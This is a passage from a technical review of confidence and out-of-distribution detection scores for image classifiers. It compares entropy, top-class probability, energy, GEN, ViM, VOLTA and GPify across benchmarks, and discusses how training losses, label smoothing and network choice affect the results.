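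The search also chose some training settings separately for each score. For VGG-13 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy, it chose networks trained without dropout for GEN and with dropout for the top-class probability, so a difference between the two scores could come from the networks. The vision transformers avoid this problem because the top-class probability and all five entropies used the same dropout setting on each dataset. GEN and the top-class probability also led on the vision transformers.

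### Other scores lead on OOD inputs

For OOD detection, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared OOD inputs only with in-distribution images that the classifier labeled correctly, so misclassified images did not affect a score's result. They grouped the OOD datasets, which included scenes, textures and house numbers, by their distance from the training data in the feature space of CLIP, a model that links images with text.

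On the VGG-13 networks, the energy score and the maximum logit performed best on near-OOD inputs. On inputs further from the training data, scores based on the geometry of the internal features became stronger. CTM measures the angle between an input's features and the weights of the closest class, while fDBD measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the input's similarity to stored training examples.

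On the vision transformers, the best near-OOD scores varied by dataset. For inputs further from the training data, the best scores mostly measured how much of an input's features lay outside the directions found in familiar inputs. Guessing entropy is the only one of the five entropies named among the OOD leaders, and only for far-OOD inputs to transformers trained on TinyImageNet. That dataset has the most classes, which fits the idea that tails are more informative when there are many classes. But this is only one of 48 combinations of training method, dataset and OOD distance, so chance could easily have produced the result.

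The tuning may have put the entropies at a disadvantage because it used errors on familiar images, and the settings that detect those errors best may not suit OOD inputs. GEN did well on ImageNet with an exponent of 0.1, but tuning for error detection could easily lead to a larger one. The test is still realistic for engineers who don't know which OOD inputs they will encounter.

Another experiment suggests that the entropies and the top-class probability mostly contain the same information. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier removed the less important directions from the transformers' features and recomputed the scores. The AUGRC improved by small and nearly equal amounts for the top-class probability and four entropies, including GEN. If the entropies contained different information, the removal would probably have affected them differently from the top-class probability.

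They also tested 47 ImageNet models. Mahalanobis++, which measures the distance between normalised features and the class averages, ranked first most often, in 34% of the comparisons. The advantage of feature-based scores on OOD inputs therefore extends beyond small images.

### Entropy under six training losses

A direct comparison of entropy with the top-class probability appears in Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*. Their main subject is a new training loss, which divides the probability given to the right class by the total probability that the network gives to that class across a batch of images. They tested it against five existing losses by training classifiers on CIFAR-10 five times with each loss, then measuring OOD detection on CIFAR-100 and on house numbers. The AUROCs for the top-class probability and entropy were:

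| Training loss | CIFAR-100, top-class → entropy | House numbers, top-class → entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Generative cross-entropy | 86.98 → 87.22 | 94.33 → 94.87 |
| Cross-entropy | 86.06 → 86.24 | 88.16 → 88.40 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 86.40 → 86.60 | 90.00 → 90.41 |
| Focal loss | 86.14 → 86.36 | 87.31 → 87.57 |
| Mean absolute error | 86.03 → 86.18 | 91.34 → 91.61 |
| Brier loss | 86.56 → 86.79 | 93.33 → 93.84 |

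Entropy did better in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 0.20 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.37 points on house numbers. The advantage is probably real, because if the two scores were equally good and the result for each loss were an independent fair coin toss, entropy would do better in all six CIFAR-100 comparisons only once in 64 times. But it is tiny, since a gain of 0.20 points means entropy correctly orders two more pairs in every thousand.

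The training loss affected AUROC much more than the switch to entropy did. On house numbers, the AUROC of entropy ranged from 87.6 with focal loss to 94.9 with generative cross-entropy, a difference of 7.3 points. Switching to entropy added at most 0.54 points for any loss. On CIFAR-100, the losses differed by only about one point, which is still several times the gain from entropy.

Zhan and colleagues did not recalibrate the baseline with temperature scaling because their small datasets left too few images for fitting a temperature. A suitable temperature might have reduced entropy's lead, as it did for one of the ImageNet transformers in the GEN experiments. Zhan and colleagues also did not test error detection.

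### VOLTA separates calibration from OOD detection

A well-calibrated classifier can still be poor at detecting OOD inputs. Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, measured both properties for their own classifier, VOLTA, and for a range of existing methods. They trained on CIFAR-10 three times per method and used CIFAR-100 as the OOD data:

| Method | ECE | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| VOLTA | 1.0% | 80.2 |
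| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.9% | 84.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.7% | 77.7 |
| Epistemic neural network | 2.8% | 78.9 |
| Split conformal prediction | 3.5% | 78.0 |
| Energy | 4.1% | 80.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 4.5% | 85.6 |
| Taylor-Sensus | 8.9% | 82.3 |
| Hyperbolic classifier | 9.2% | 86.1 |
| SWAG | 9.4% | 79.8 |

Temperature scaling had the third-lowest calibration error but the lowest AUROC. The hyperbolic classifier, which measures distances in a curved space, had the highest AUROC and almost the worst calibration. These results fit the earlier argument that calibration on familiar inputs does not determine how well a score detects unfamiliar ones.

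Ray and Srivastava's table gives little support for the fundamental trade-off they describe between OOD detection and calibration. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions made with dropout still active, came second on calibration and third on OOD detection. Across the ten methods, the rank correlation between calibration error and AUROC is only about 0.28.

VOLTA also has an advantage in this comparison because it starts from the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet, whereas the other methods used a small network trained only on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has many more kinds of object, so VOLTA's features may already represent some of the CIFAR-100 classes that are meant to be unfamiliar.

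VOLTA detects OOD inputs with a top-class probability computed at a fixed temperature of 0.1, not at the temperature it chooses for calibration, so its AUROC doesn't measure how well its calibrated confidence detects them. Several of the methods compared with it used entropy, but on differently trained networks. The results therefore can't show whether entropy is better than a calibrated top-class probability.

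### How the test set can decide the winner

Using OOD images to choose a score's settings can inflate its lead, as may have happened with GEN. The choice of OOD inputs matters even when the settings are chosen fairly. In the experiments of Zhan and colleagues, the training loss made a very large difference when the OOD inputs were house numbers but hardly any when they were CIFAR-100 images. Labels such as "far" also depend on the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier classified house numbers as mid-OOD for the CIFAR networks but as far-OOD for the TinyImageNet ones.

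Broad groups of OOD data can also hide differences between scores. OpenOOD, a widely used set of standard tests, divides OOD data into near and far, and the best detector in its results varies by benchmark. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used that division for transformers trained on CIFAR-100, eight scores tied on far-OOD data. With three groups, kernel PCA reconstruction error stood out in the middle group, and two other scores stood out in the far group.

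Easy test datasets can raise an average score and hide weaker results on hard ones. For VOLTA trained on CIFAR-100, Ray and Srivastava report AUROCs of 68.7 for CIFAR-10, 84.7 for house numbers and 90.2 for random noise. The average, 81.2, is a poor guide to performance on the hard case of unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs. Synthetic blobs also raised KL Matching's original average.

The choice of measure matters less. In 83% of the 48 OOD combinations, the best score by AUGRC was also in the top group by FPR95. But the top groups contained 4.1 scores on average by FPR95 and 2.5 by AUGRC, so FPR95 was worse at separating scores of similar quality.

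### Right answers counted as failures

A classifier can still label an altered image correctly. Suppose it receives 100 blurred photographs of cats and dogs and gets 80 right. A test that treats blur as OOD counts all 100 as positive cases, while an error-detection test counts only the 20 wrong predictions.

Suppose a classifier gets 20 of 100 blurred photographs wrong, and a perfect error detector ranks those 20 as more suspect than every correct prediction but scores the other 80 like correct predictions on clear photographs. Its AUROC for separating the blurred photographs from correctly classified clear ones is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. A perfect blur detector gets 100%, but using it to reject predictions would discard the 80 correct ones. Although the blur detector is better for noticing a dirty lens, the error detector is much better for deciding which predictions to trust.

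Tests that combine errors and OOD inputs avoid this problem if they count only wrong or impossible predictions as failures. Their results then depend on the mixture. If the successes are all correctly classified familiar inputs, the combined AUROC is the average of the error and OOD AUROCs, weighted by each group's share of the failures. Take two invented scores:

| Score | Errors | OOD inputs | 80% of failures are errors | 50% are errors |
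|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 88.0 | 85.0 |
| B | 85 | 90 | 86.0 | 87.5 |

Score A performs better whenever errors make up more than two thirds of the failures, so the ranking can change even if the scores and the classifier stay the same. A combined result is therefore useful only if its mix of failures resembles the mix the classifier will encounter.

This may partly explain why different medical-imaging benchmark studies recommend different scores. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, in one earlier benchmark that combined several sources of failure, no score beat the top-class probability on all of them. In OpenMIBOOD, which tests OOD detection, feature-based scores performed best. Li, Lu and colleagues' objection that OOD detectors answer the wrong question also applies to such recommendations.

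### Differences between the networks

The network can matter more than the score. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the raw top-class probability had an AUROC of 86.1 for the cross-entropy networks of Zhan and colleagues, while the temperature-scaled network of Ray and Srivastava had 77.7. Zhan and colleagues used deeper networks and much stronger data augmentation, so this gap is not evidence against temperature scaling.

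In a 2026 study that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarise, Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors on 56 ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different training recipes. No detector was best for all the networks. Average OOD detection improved with accuracy up to a point, then fell slightly for recipes that raised accuracy through strong regularisation.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict the best scores from the geometry of a network's features, without OOD data. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18, another convolutional design, where it produced a shortlist of about eight scores for each network. The strongest single fixed score fell short of the best of all 22, and using the best score on the shortlist instead reduced that shortfall by 55% to 80%. This comparison favors the predictor, because an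 engineer would still have to choose one score from the list, but the shortlists also beat random lists of the same length. On fine-tuned transformers and ImageNet models, random lists did about as well as the predicted ones.

Error detection is also hard to compare across networks because accuracy affects the AURC. On CIFAR-100, Ray and Srivastava report an AURC of 12.9% for VOLTA and 15.7% for Taylor-Sensus, with accuracies of 66.5% and 62.7%. At those accuracies, even a perfect ranking of errors would give AURCs of 6.4% and 8.0%. More than half of VOLTA's lead could therefore come from its higher accuracy rather than from better error detection.

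### How large a difference has to be

Training the same network again with a different random seed gives a different AUROC. If two methods have similar variation between runs, a standard t-test at the 5% level requires their averages to differ by about 1.5 standard deviations with five runs each, or 2.3 with three. Applied to the two 2026 comparisons, this gives:

| Comparison | Runs | Standard deviation | Difference needed |
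|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 5 | up to 0.6 points | up to 0.9 points |
| Zhan and colleagues, house numbers, cross-entropy | 5 | 3.4 points | 5.0 points |
| Ray and Srivastava, CIFAR-100 | 3 | about 1.2 points | 2.7 points |

By this standard, generative cross-entropy's 6.5-point gain over ordinary cross-entropy on house numbers is unlikely to be due to chance, but its one-point lead over the Brier loss could easily be. VOLTA's 2.6-point lead over temperature scaling falls just short of the standard, and Ray and Srivastava also found no significant difference between the two.

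These thresholds apply to methods that ran on separately trained networks, which can include methods that need no training of their own. Temperature scaling, the energy score, Mahalanobis distance and split conformal prediction all leave the predicted class unchanged, so they would have the same accuracy on one network. Ray and Srivastava trained new networks for each method, so the accuracies they report for these four range from 86.5% to 87.0%. Some of the differences in AUROC between the four must also come from training separate networks.

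A smaller difference is enough to tell two scores apart when both are computed on the same networks, because a run that is bad for one is usually bad for the other. The right test subtracts one AUROC from the other within each run and checks how much those differences vary. Entropy's consistent lead of 0.2 points can therefore be real even though the AUROCs themselves vary by up to 0.6 points between runs. But that lead is far too small to matter when choosing a different training loss can change far-OOD detection by several points.

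## Where the shape of the vector gives no warning

A better full-vector score cannot help when an input's vector looks just like those of familiar, correctly classified inputs. This can happen in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

### The lost level of the logits

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Every full-vector score is therefore the same for the logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10), although their maximum logits and energy scores differ.

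Liu and colleagues, who proposed the energy score, explain that familiar inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy than OOD inputs. The logarithm of the top-class probability is the sum of these two quantities, so the differences largely cancel. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number differ by about four units in each quantity, but by only about 0.01 in the sum.

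Switching to the energy score or the maximum logit restores the logits' common level, which softmax discards, but that level is not always a reliable sign of familiarity. Adding a constant to all the logits leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged, so the loss does not directly constrain their common level. Whether familiar images end up with a higher level therefore depends on the architecture and the training recipe. This may be why the energy score slightly beat GEN on ViT but trailed it by more than ten points on ResNet-50-D and DeiT.

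### Larger logits mean more certainty

Multiplying all the logits by the same number k does change the vector, in the same way as a temperature of 1/k. With gⱼ again the gap between the largest logit and that of another class j, the top-class probability becomes

1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−k gⱼ))

Increasing k shrinks every term in the sum that has a positive gap, and no gap is negative, so the top-class probability rises. It approaches 1 if a single class has the largest logit. For the logits (2, 1, 0), it is 0.67 at k = 1, 0.87 at k = 2 and 0.993 at k = 5.

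Entropy gives no warning either, because it never rises as k increases. Its derivative with respect to k is −k times the probability-weighted variance of the logits. In the example, entropy falls from 0.83 at k = 1 to 0.04 at k = 5.

*Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling* (2017) illustrates the problem with an ImageNet photograph. Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu multiplied its pixel values by 0.7, 1 and 1.3, and the top-class probability rose from 0.88 to 0.92 to 0.97, although brightening the picture adds no evidence about what it shows. In a network with no bias terms (constants added in each layer) and only ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, multiplying the input by k multiplies every logit by k. Most networks have biases, so this holds only roughly for them.

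*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a version that allows for biases. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes the logits in each region as Vx + a, for some matrix V and vector a. As an input x is multiplied by a growing number t, the point tx eventually stays in one region, where its logits are tVx + a. The gaps between the logits then grow linearly with t, and the top-class probability approaches 1.

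The theorem requires that the network be piecewise linear up to the logits and that the input be free to grow without limit. No two classes may have identical rows of V in any region, because the gap between their logits would then stay constant however far the input moved. The result holds for almost every direction, except those in which the leading classes tie.

That last condition limits how the theorem applies to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that a bounded range rules out arbitrarily high confidence. Pearce and colleagues also doubt that magnified inputs are a good model of unfamiliar ones, and ask whether a digit with brighter pixels should count as OOD. These are fair objections to using the theorem as a general explanation of OOD failures. But confidence can rise without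 good reason even when inputs are not extreme, as it did for the photograph that was only 30% brighter.

For bounded inputs, Hein and colleagues propose training the network to give low confidence far from the training data. Their method lowers confidence at artificial inputs and at the nearby points where the network is most confident. In their tests, this greatly reduced confidence far from the data while preserving accuracy and high confidence on ordinary images.

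Subramanya and colleagues instead fit a Gaussian distribution to each class's logits and use Bayes' rule to turn the densities into class probabilities. This only partly solves the problem, because Bayes' rule divides by the total density and so discards its overall level, much as softmax discards the level of the logits. For example, if two equally common classes have distributions with means of −1 and 1 and a variance of 1, a point at 10 is extremely unlikely under both, but its probability of belonging to the second class is 0.999999998. In Subramanya and colleagues' experiments, the new confidence fell steadily as they added noise to images, while the softmax confidence did not. For blurred and compressed ImageNet photographs, however, the two behaved similarly.

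### Unfamiliar inputs with ordinary vectors

A classifier can also respond to an unfamiliar object as if it were a known one. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces part of the problem to the last layer, which computes the logits from the network's internal features. The BiT network it uses has 2,048 features and 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions in the feature space have no effect on any logit. An image can be very unusual along those directions and still get an ordinary probability vector.

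To detect such images, they use a score called the *residual*. They find the directions along which the features of training images vary most, 1,000 of them for BiT, and measure how much of a new image's feature vector lies outside those directions. These are the AUROCs on BiT, with ImageNet as the familiar data:

| Score | Computed from | Textures | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
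| Top-class probability | probabilities | 79.8 | 87.9 | 84.2 | 57.1 |
| KL Matching | probabilities | 86.9 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 65.7 |
| Energy | logits | 81.1 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 63.6 |
| Residual | features | 97.7 | 76.8 | 80.6 | 81.6 |

With thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images, KL Matching missed 51% of the texture images and the residual missed 11%. So at least 40% of the textures had vectors ordinary enough to pass KL Matching but features unusual enough for the residual to detect. On iNaturalist's plant photographs, KL Matching missed 33% and the residual missed 80%, so at least 47% had an unusual vector but an ordinary residual.

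Wang and colleagues suggest that the residual does poorly on iNaturalist because it ignores which classes an image resembles, and spotting an unknown species depends on subtle differences between similar classes. The average residuals, 4.65 for iNaturalist and 8.16 for textures, fit this explanation. The gap on ImageNet-O is less informative because that collection was built from images that fool detectors based on a classifier's outputs.

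The directions lost in the last layer can't be the whole explanation. DeiT has 768 features and 1,000 logits, so its last layer need not lose any direction. Yet the residual still had a higher average AUROC than the energy score, 84.2 against 72.8. Some of the information may reach the logits without having much effect on the usual scores.

Chance in training also matters. Zhan and colleagues found that cross-entropy training with some random seeds produced CIFAR-10 networks that gave very confident labels to images of house numbers, which resemble none of the ten classes. Entropy could hardly separate these images from familiar ones in those networks. People can also deliberately alter an input so that it gets an ordinary vector.

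### Familiar inputs that are truly ambiguous

The opposite mistake is a false alarm on a familiar input. *GPify* (Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and Krüger, 2026) gives the example of a classifier trained on Japanese spitzes and arctic foxes, which often look alike. A good classifier should be unsure about many photographs of these animals. It should also be unsure about a photograph of a penguin, and it may output the same vector for the penguin as for an ambiguous spitz or fox.

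Suppose that 10% of the familiar photographs are ambiguous, with top-class probabilities spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.6, and that all the others score above 0.9. A photograph of a penguin scores 0.58. A threshold of 0.6 flags the penguin but also every ambiguous photograph. To accept 95% of the familiar photographs, an engineer has to lower the threshold to 0.55, which also lets the penguin through.

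As with the scrawled digit, more training data won't solve this. Class templates can treat the usual splits between similar classes as normal, but then a penguin that produces such a split also looks normal. A better remedy is to add a score that measures how unusual the input is, regardless of how close it is to the boundary between the classes. The ambiguous fox then counts as familiar, while its low top-class probability still marks the prediction as doubtful.

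### How training reshapes the small probabilities

Full-vector scores rely on small probabilities, which common training techniques change. *Label smoothing* replaces the usual targets of 1 for the right class and 0 for each of the others with 1 − α + α/K and α/K. With α = 0.1 and K = 1,000 classes, these targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001. If a network reproduces them exactly, its output for a perfectly clear photograph has an entropy of 1.0. GEN with its usual settings gives the same vector a score of 40, out of a maximum of 63. This is harmful because, in practice, smoothing also changes the order in which the scores rank inputs.

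Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, changing only the amount of label smoothing. Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate across all predictions, but made the top-class probability less useful for identifying errors. When the researchers allowed at most 1% of accepted predictions to be wrong, they could accept almost none of the smoothed networks' predictions. Other scores computed from the probability vector behaved similarly, so using more of the vector did not solve the problem.

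Their explanation comes from the gradients. Let r be the true chance that the predicted class is right and p₁ its current probability. With ordinary labels, training pushes that class's logit up, on average, in proportion to r − p₁. With smoothing, the push is (1 − α)r + α/K − p₁. Smoothing therefore adds a downward push of

α(r − 1/K)

Label smoothing holds back the logits of good predictions more than those of doubtful ones. With ten classes and α = 0.1, it lowers the average training target for the predicted class by 0.085 when the prediction has a 95% chance of being right, and by 0.04 when the chance is 50%. If the network fitted every input perfectly, the top probability p₁ would equal (1 − α)r + α/K, where r is the chance of being right and K is the number of classes, and smoothing would not change how predictions rank by confidence. But real networks fit some inputs much better than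 others. In one street scene, a smoothed network labelled part of the pavement as road with high confidence, while a network trained with ordinary labels made the same mistake with much lower confidence.

Xia and colleagues recommend *logit normalisation*, which divides an input's logits by a measure of their overall size. This lowers confidence more when the largest logit is high, which offsets the uneven effect of smoothing. Normalisation recovered most of the lost performance without retraining.

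*Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that smoothing improved accuracy and ECE but made OOD detection worse at every strength tested, and that more smoothing did more damage. But *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that smoothing usually helped a score based on distances to the nearest training examples in the network's internal features. Smoothing tends to pull the examples of each class into tight clusters, which makes these distances more useful.

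*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) reports a similar split for MixUp, which trains on blends of two images with blended labels. MixUp lowered the average AUROC by 3.6% for the top-class probability, 15.3% for the energy score and 21.0% for ODIN, but raised it by 2.5% for a nearest-neighbour score on internal features.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), mentioned earlier, is the broadest test that includes GEN and KL Matching. It compares 56 ImageNet training recipes. Among networks less accurate than the standard one (76.2% accuracy), the AUROC of GEN and of the top-class probability rose steeply with accuracy. Most of these weaker networks were trained adversarially, on deliberately altered images. Among more accurate networks, AUROC fell noticeably for ReAct and SCALE, which modify internal activations before computing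 the energy score, but it hardly fell for GEN and did not fall for KL Matching.

Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation, including MixUp, narrowed the range of the maximum logits, so those of familiar and OOD images overlapped more. KL Matching may be less affected because it builds its templates from the same network's vectors, so a training recipe that changes the usual vectors changes the templates too. They did not test this explanation. They also compared whole recipes, so their results don't isolate the effect of label smoothing on GEN.

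Training can also make the vector more informative. Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose the IsoMax loss, which replaces each logit with minus the distance between the input's features and a learned point for that class. During training, they multiply the distances by 10. They then remove this factor when the network is in use, which has the same effect as a temperature of 10 and makes the probability vectors nearly uniform. Averaged over 18 combinations of network, training data and OOD collection, the AUROCs were:

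| Training loss | Top-class probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 86.6 | 87.4 |
| IsoMax | 94.3 | 95.5 |

The loss added about eight points, and entropy added about one. On CIFAR-100, entropy's lead grew from 1.7 points with ordinary training to 2.6 with IsoMax, so the rest of the vector became somewhat more useful. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. However, the probabilities in these nearly uniform vectors need to be rescaled before they can be read as the chance of being right.

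### Why softmax confidence still detects much OOD data

The top-class probability has held up well as a baseline on unfamiliar inputs, despite the many ways it can fail. Pearce and colleagues give two reasons.

Training makes a deep network respond to the features that distinguish its own classes. An unfamiliar input usually lacks most of them or has them in odd combinations, so the network's final features for it tend to be small. This shrinks the gaps between the logits and spreads out the probabilities. Magnifying an input has the opposite effect.

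They tested the idea on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels, which allow 2⁸¹ images. They generated 2²⁷ random images, about 134 million, and looked at the ones the network was most confident about. These were noisy but contained recognisable features of the digits.

The other reason is how the last layer arranges the classes. Each class has a weight vector, and training tends to spread these vectors as far apart as possible, which means 120 degrees for three classes. An input whose features point in an unusual direction is then likely to fall between classes and get a low top-class probability. One experiment tested whether this matters by training a small network on three digit classes, with the weight vectors frozen in different arrangements, and using pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. Accuracy stayed at about 99.5% with every arrangement, but OOD detection was much worse with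 the poor ones.

They also estimated how much each kind of failure lowers AUROC. They trained ResNet-18 networks on each of five small image datasets, using the other four as OOD data. Averaged over the datasets, the AUROC was 87.7 for the top-class probability, 88.4 for entropy and 92.6 for a density model of the final features. They attribute the 4.2 points between entropy and the density model to OOD inputs that land in regions of high confidence and to familiar inputs that are ambiguous. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, up to a perfect 100, to *feature overlap*, where familiar and OOD inputs get the same final features.

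| Training data | High-confidence regions and ambiguity | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average of all five | 4.2 | 7.4 |

If this division is right, a better formula for scoring the full vector can recover only part of the smaller loss. The probability vector is computed from the final features, and no score computed from those features can recover the loss from overlap. However, the estimate of the loss from overlap may be too high, because it includes any errors in the density model.

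Networks pretrained on ImageNet largely avoided both problems, with an average AUROC of 99.5 for entropy and 100.0 for the density model. But the datasets in that test included satellite images, flowers and pets, which are easy to tell apart. Pearce and colleagues warn that softmax confidence may work less well when the OOD data does not come from an unrelated dataset. Near-OOD inputs, such as a wolf shown to a dog classifier, are the most obvious concern.

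### Adding information from inside the network

Several of these failures have the same remedy, which is to combine the classifier's output with a measure of its internal features. The ViM score of Wang and colleagues is equivalent to

c × residual − ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The second term is the energy score. The constant c scales the residual so that its average over training images equals the average maximum logit. ViM works as if the classifier had an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, with c × residual as its logit. When this logit is 1, the extra class gets 20% of the probability if the other logits are (2, 1, 0), but only 0.001% if they are (12, 11, 10). ViM therefore uses the level of the logits as well as the features.

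Liu and colleagues, who proposed GEN, combine their score with the residual by multiplying the two. The table gives averages over the same six ImageNet classifiers and four OOD collections as in their main tests:

| Score | AUROC | OOD images accepted with 95% of familiar ones |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.1 | 61.1% |
| Entropy | 83.1 | 57.6% |
| KL Matching | 85.1 | 55.1% |
| GEN | 85.7 | 54.5% |
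| Residual | 87.4 | 53.0% |
| ViM | 90.5 | 44.3% |
| GEN × residual | 90.5 | 44.2% |

GEN and KL Matching almost tie, even though only KL Matching considers which classes share the probability. Adding the residual improves GEN by nearly five points. Liu and colleagues used the output alone, partly because they hypothesized that the final features contain very little information beyond the logits. This improvement is evidence against that hypothesis, at least for the information that GEN extracts.

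The benefit depends heavily on the network. For BiT, the combination raised GEN's average AUROC from 80.0 to 91.6 and its AUROC on textures from 81.5 to 98.5. For DeiT, the average rose only from 84.6 to 85.6, but the share of OOD images accepted increased from 59.7% to 67.5%. Computing the residual also requires training data and access to the network's internals, which users of a commercial classifier often don't have.

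GPify, the method of Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, adds a density model instead. The model is a *normalising flow*, a reversible network that transforms features into a simple Gaussian distribution so that their density is easy to compute. The score for C classes is

(p₁ − 1/C) × F + 1/C

where p₁ is the top-class probability and F is the share of reference inputs whose density is no higher than the new input's. If F is 0, the score falls to 1/C, however confident the classifier is. With 100 classes, a top-class probability of 0.90 and an F of 0.05, the score is 0.05.

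F is a percentile, much like the p-values described earlier, and not the probability that an input is familiar. The score therefore isn't the probability that the input is familiar and the prediction is right, although Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues interpret it that way. A perfectly typical input has an F of about 0.5, which turns a top-class probability of 0.90 into a score of 0.46. The score can still rank predictions well, but it is much too low to read as the chance of being right.

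They trained four networks on 100 ImageNet classes and used 50 other classes as OOD data. Each cell gives the AUROC for detecting errors, then for detecting OOD images:

| Network | Top-class probability | Density model | GPify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 89.7 / 79.9 | 80.9 / 82.7 | 90.5 / 93.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 87.6 / 75.9 | 82.2 / 75.8 | 87.8 / 75.8 |
| ViT-B16 | 83.3 / 72.5 | 85.9 / 76.4 | 86.2 / 75.9 |
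| Swin-B | 90.9 / 81.8 | 86.4 / 81.5 | 90.5 / 83.3 |

The density model alone was clearly worse than the top-class probability at detecting errors on three of the four networks. On the same task, GPify came within half a point of the top-class probability or beat it. In OOD detection, GPify gained 14 points on ResNet-34 but little or nothing on the other networks.

That one large gain needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. SIRC, an earlier formula that can combine the same two signals, reached only 81.0 on the same OOD test. GPify reached only 83.9 when the reference inputs were real images instead of samples from the density model. All four networks were also trained with MixUp, which may have made the top-class probability a weaker baseline.
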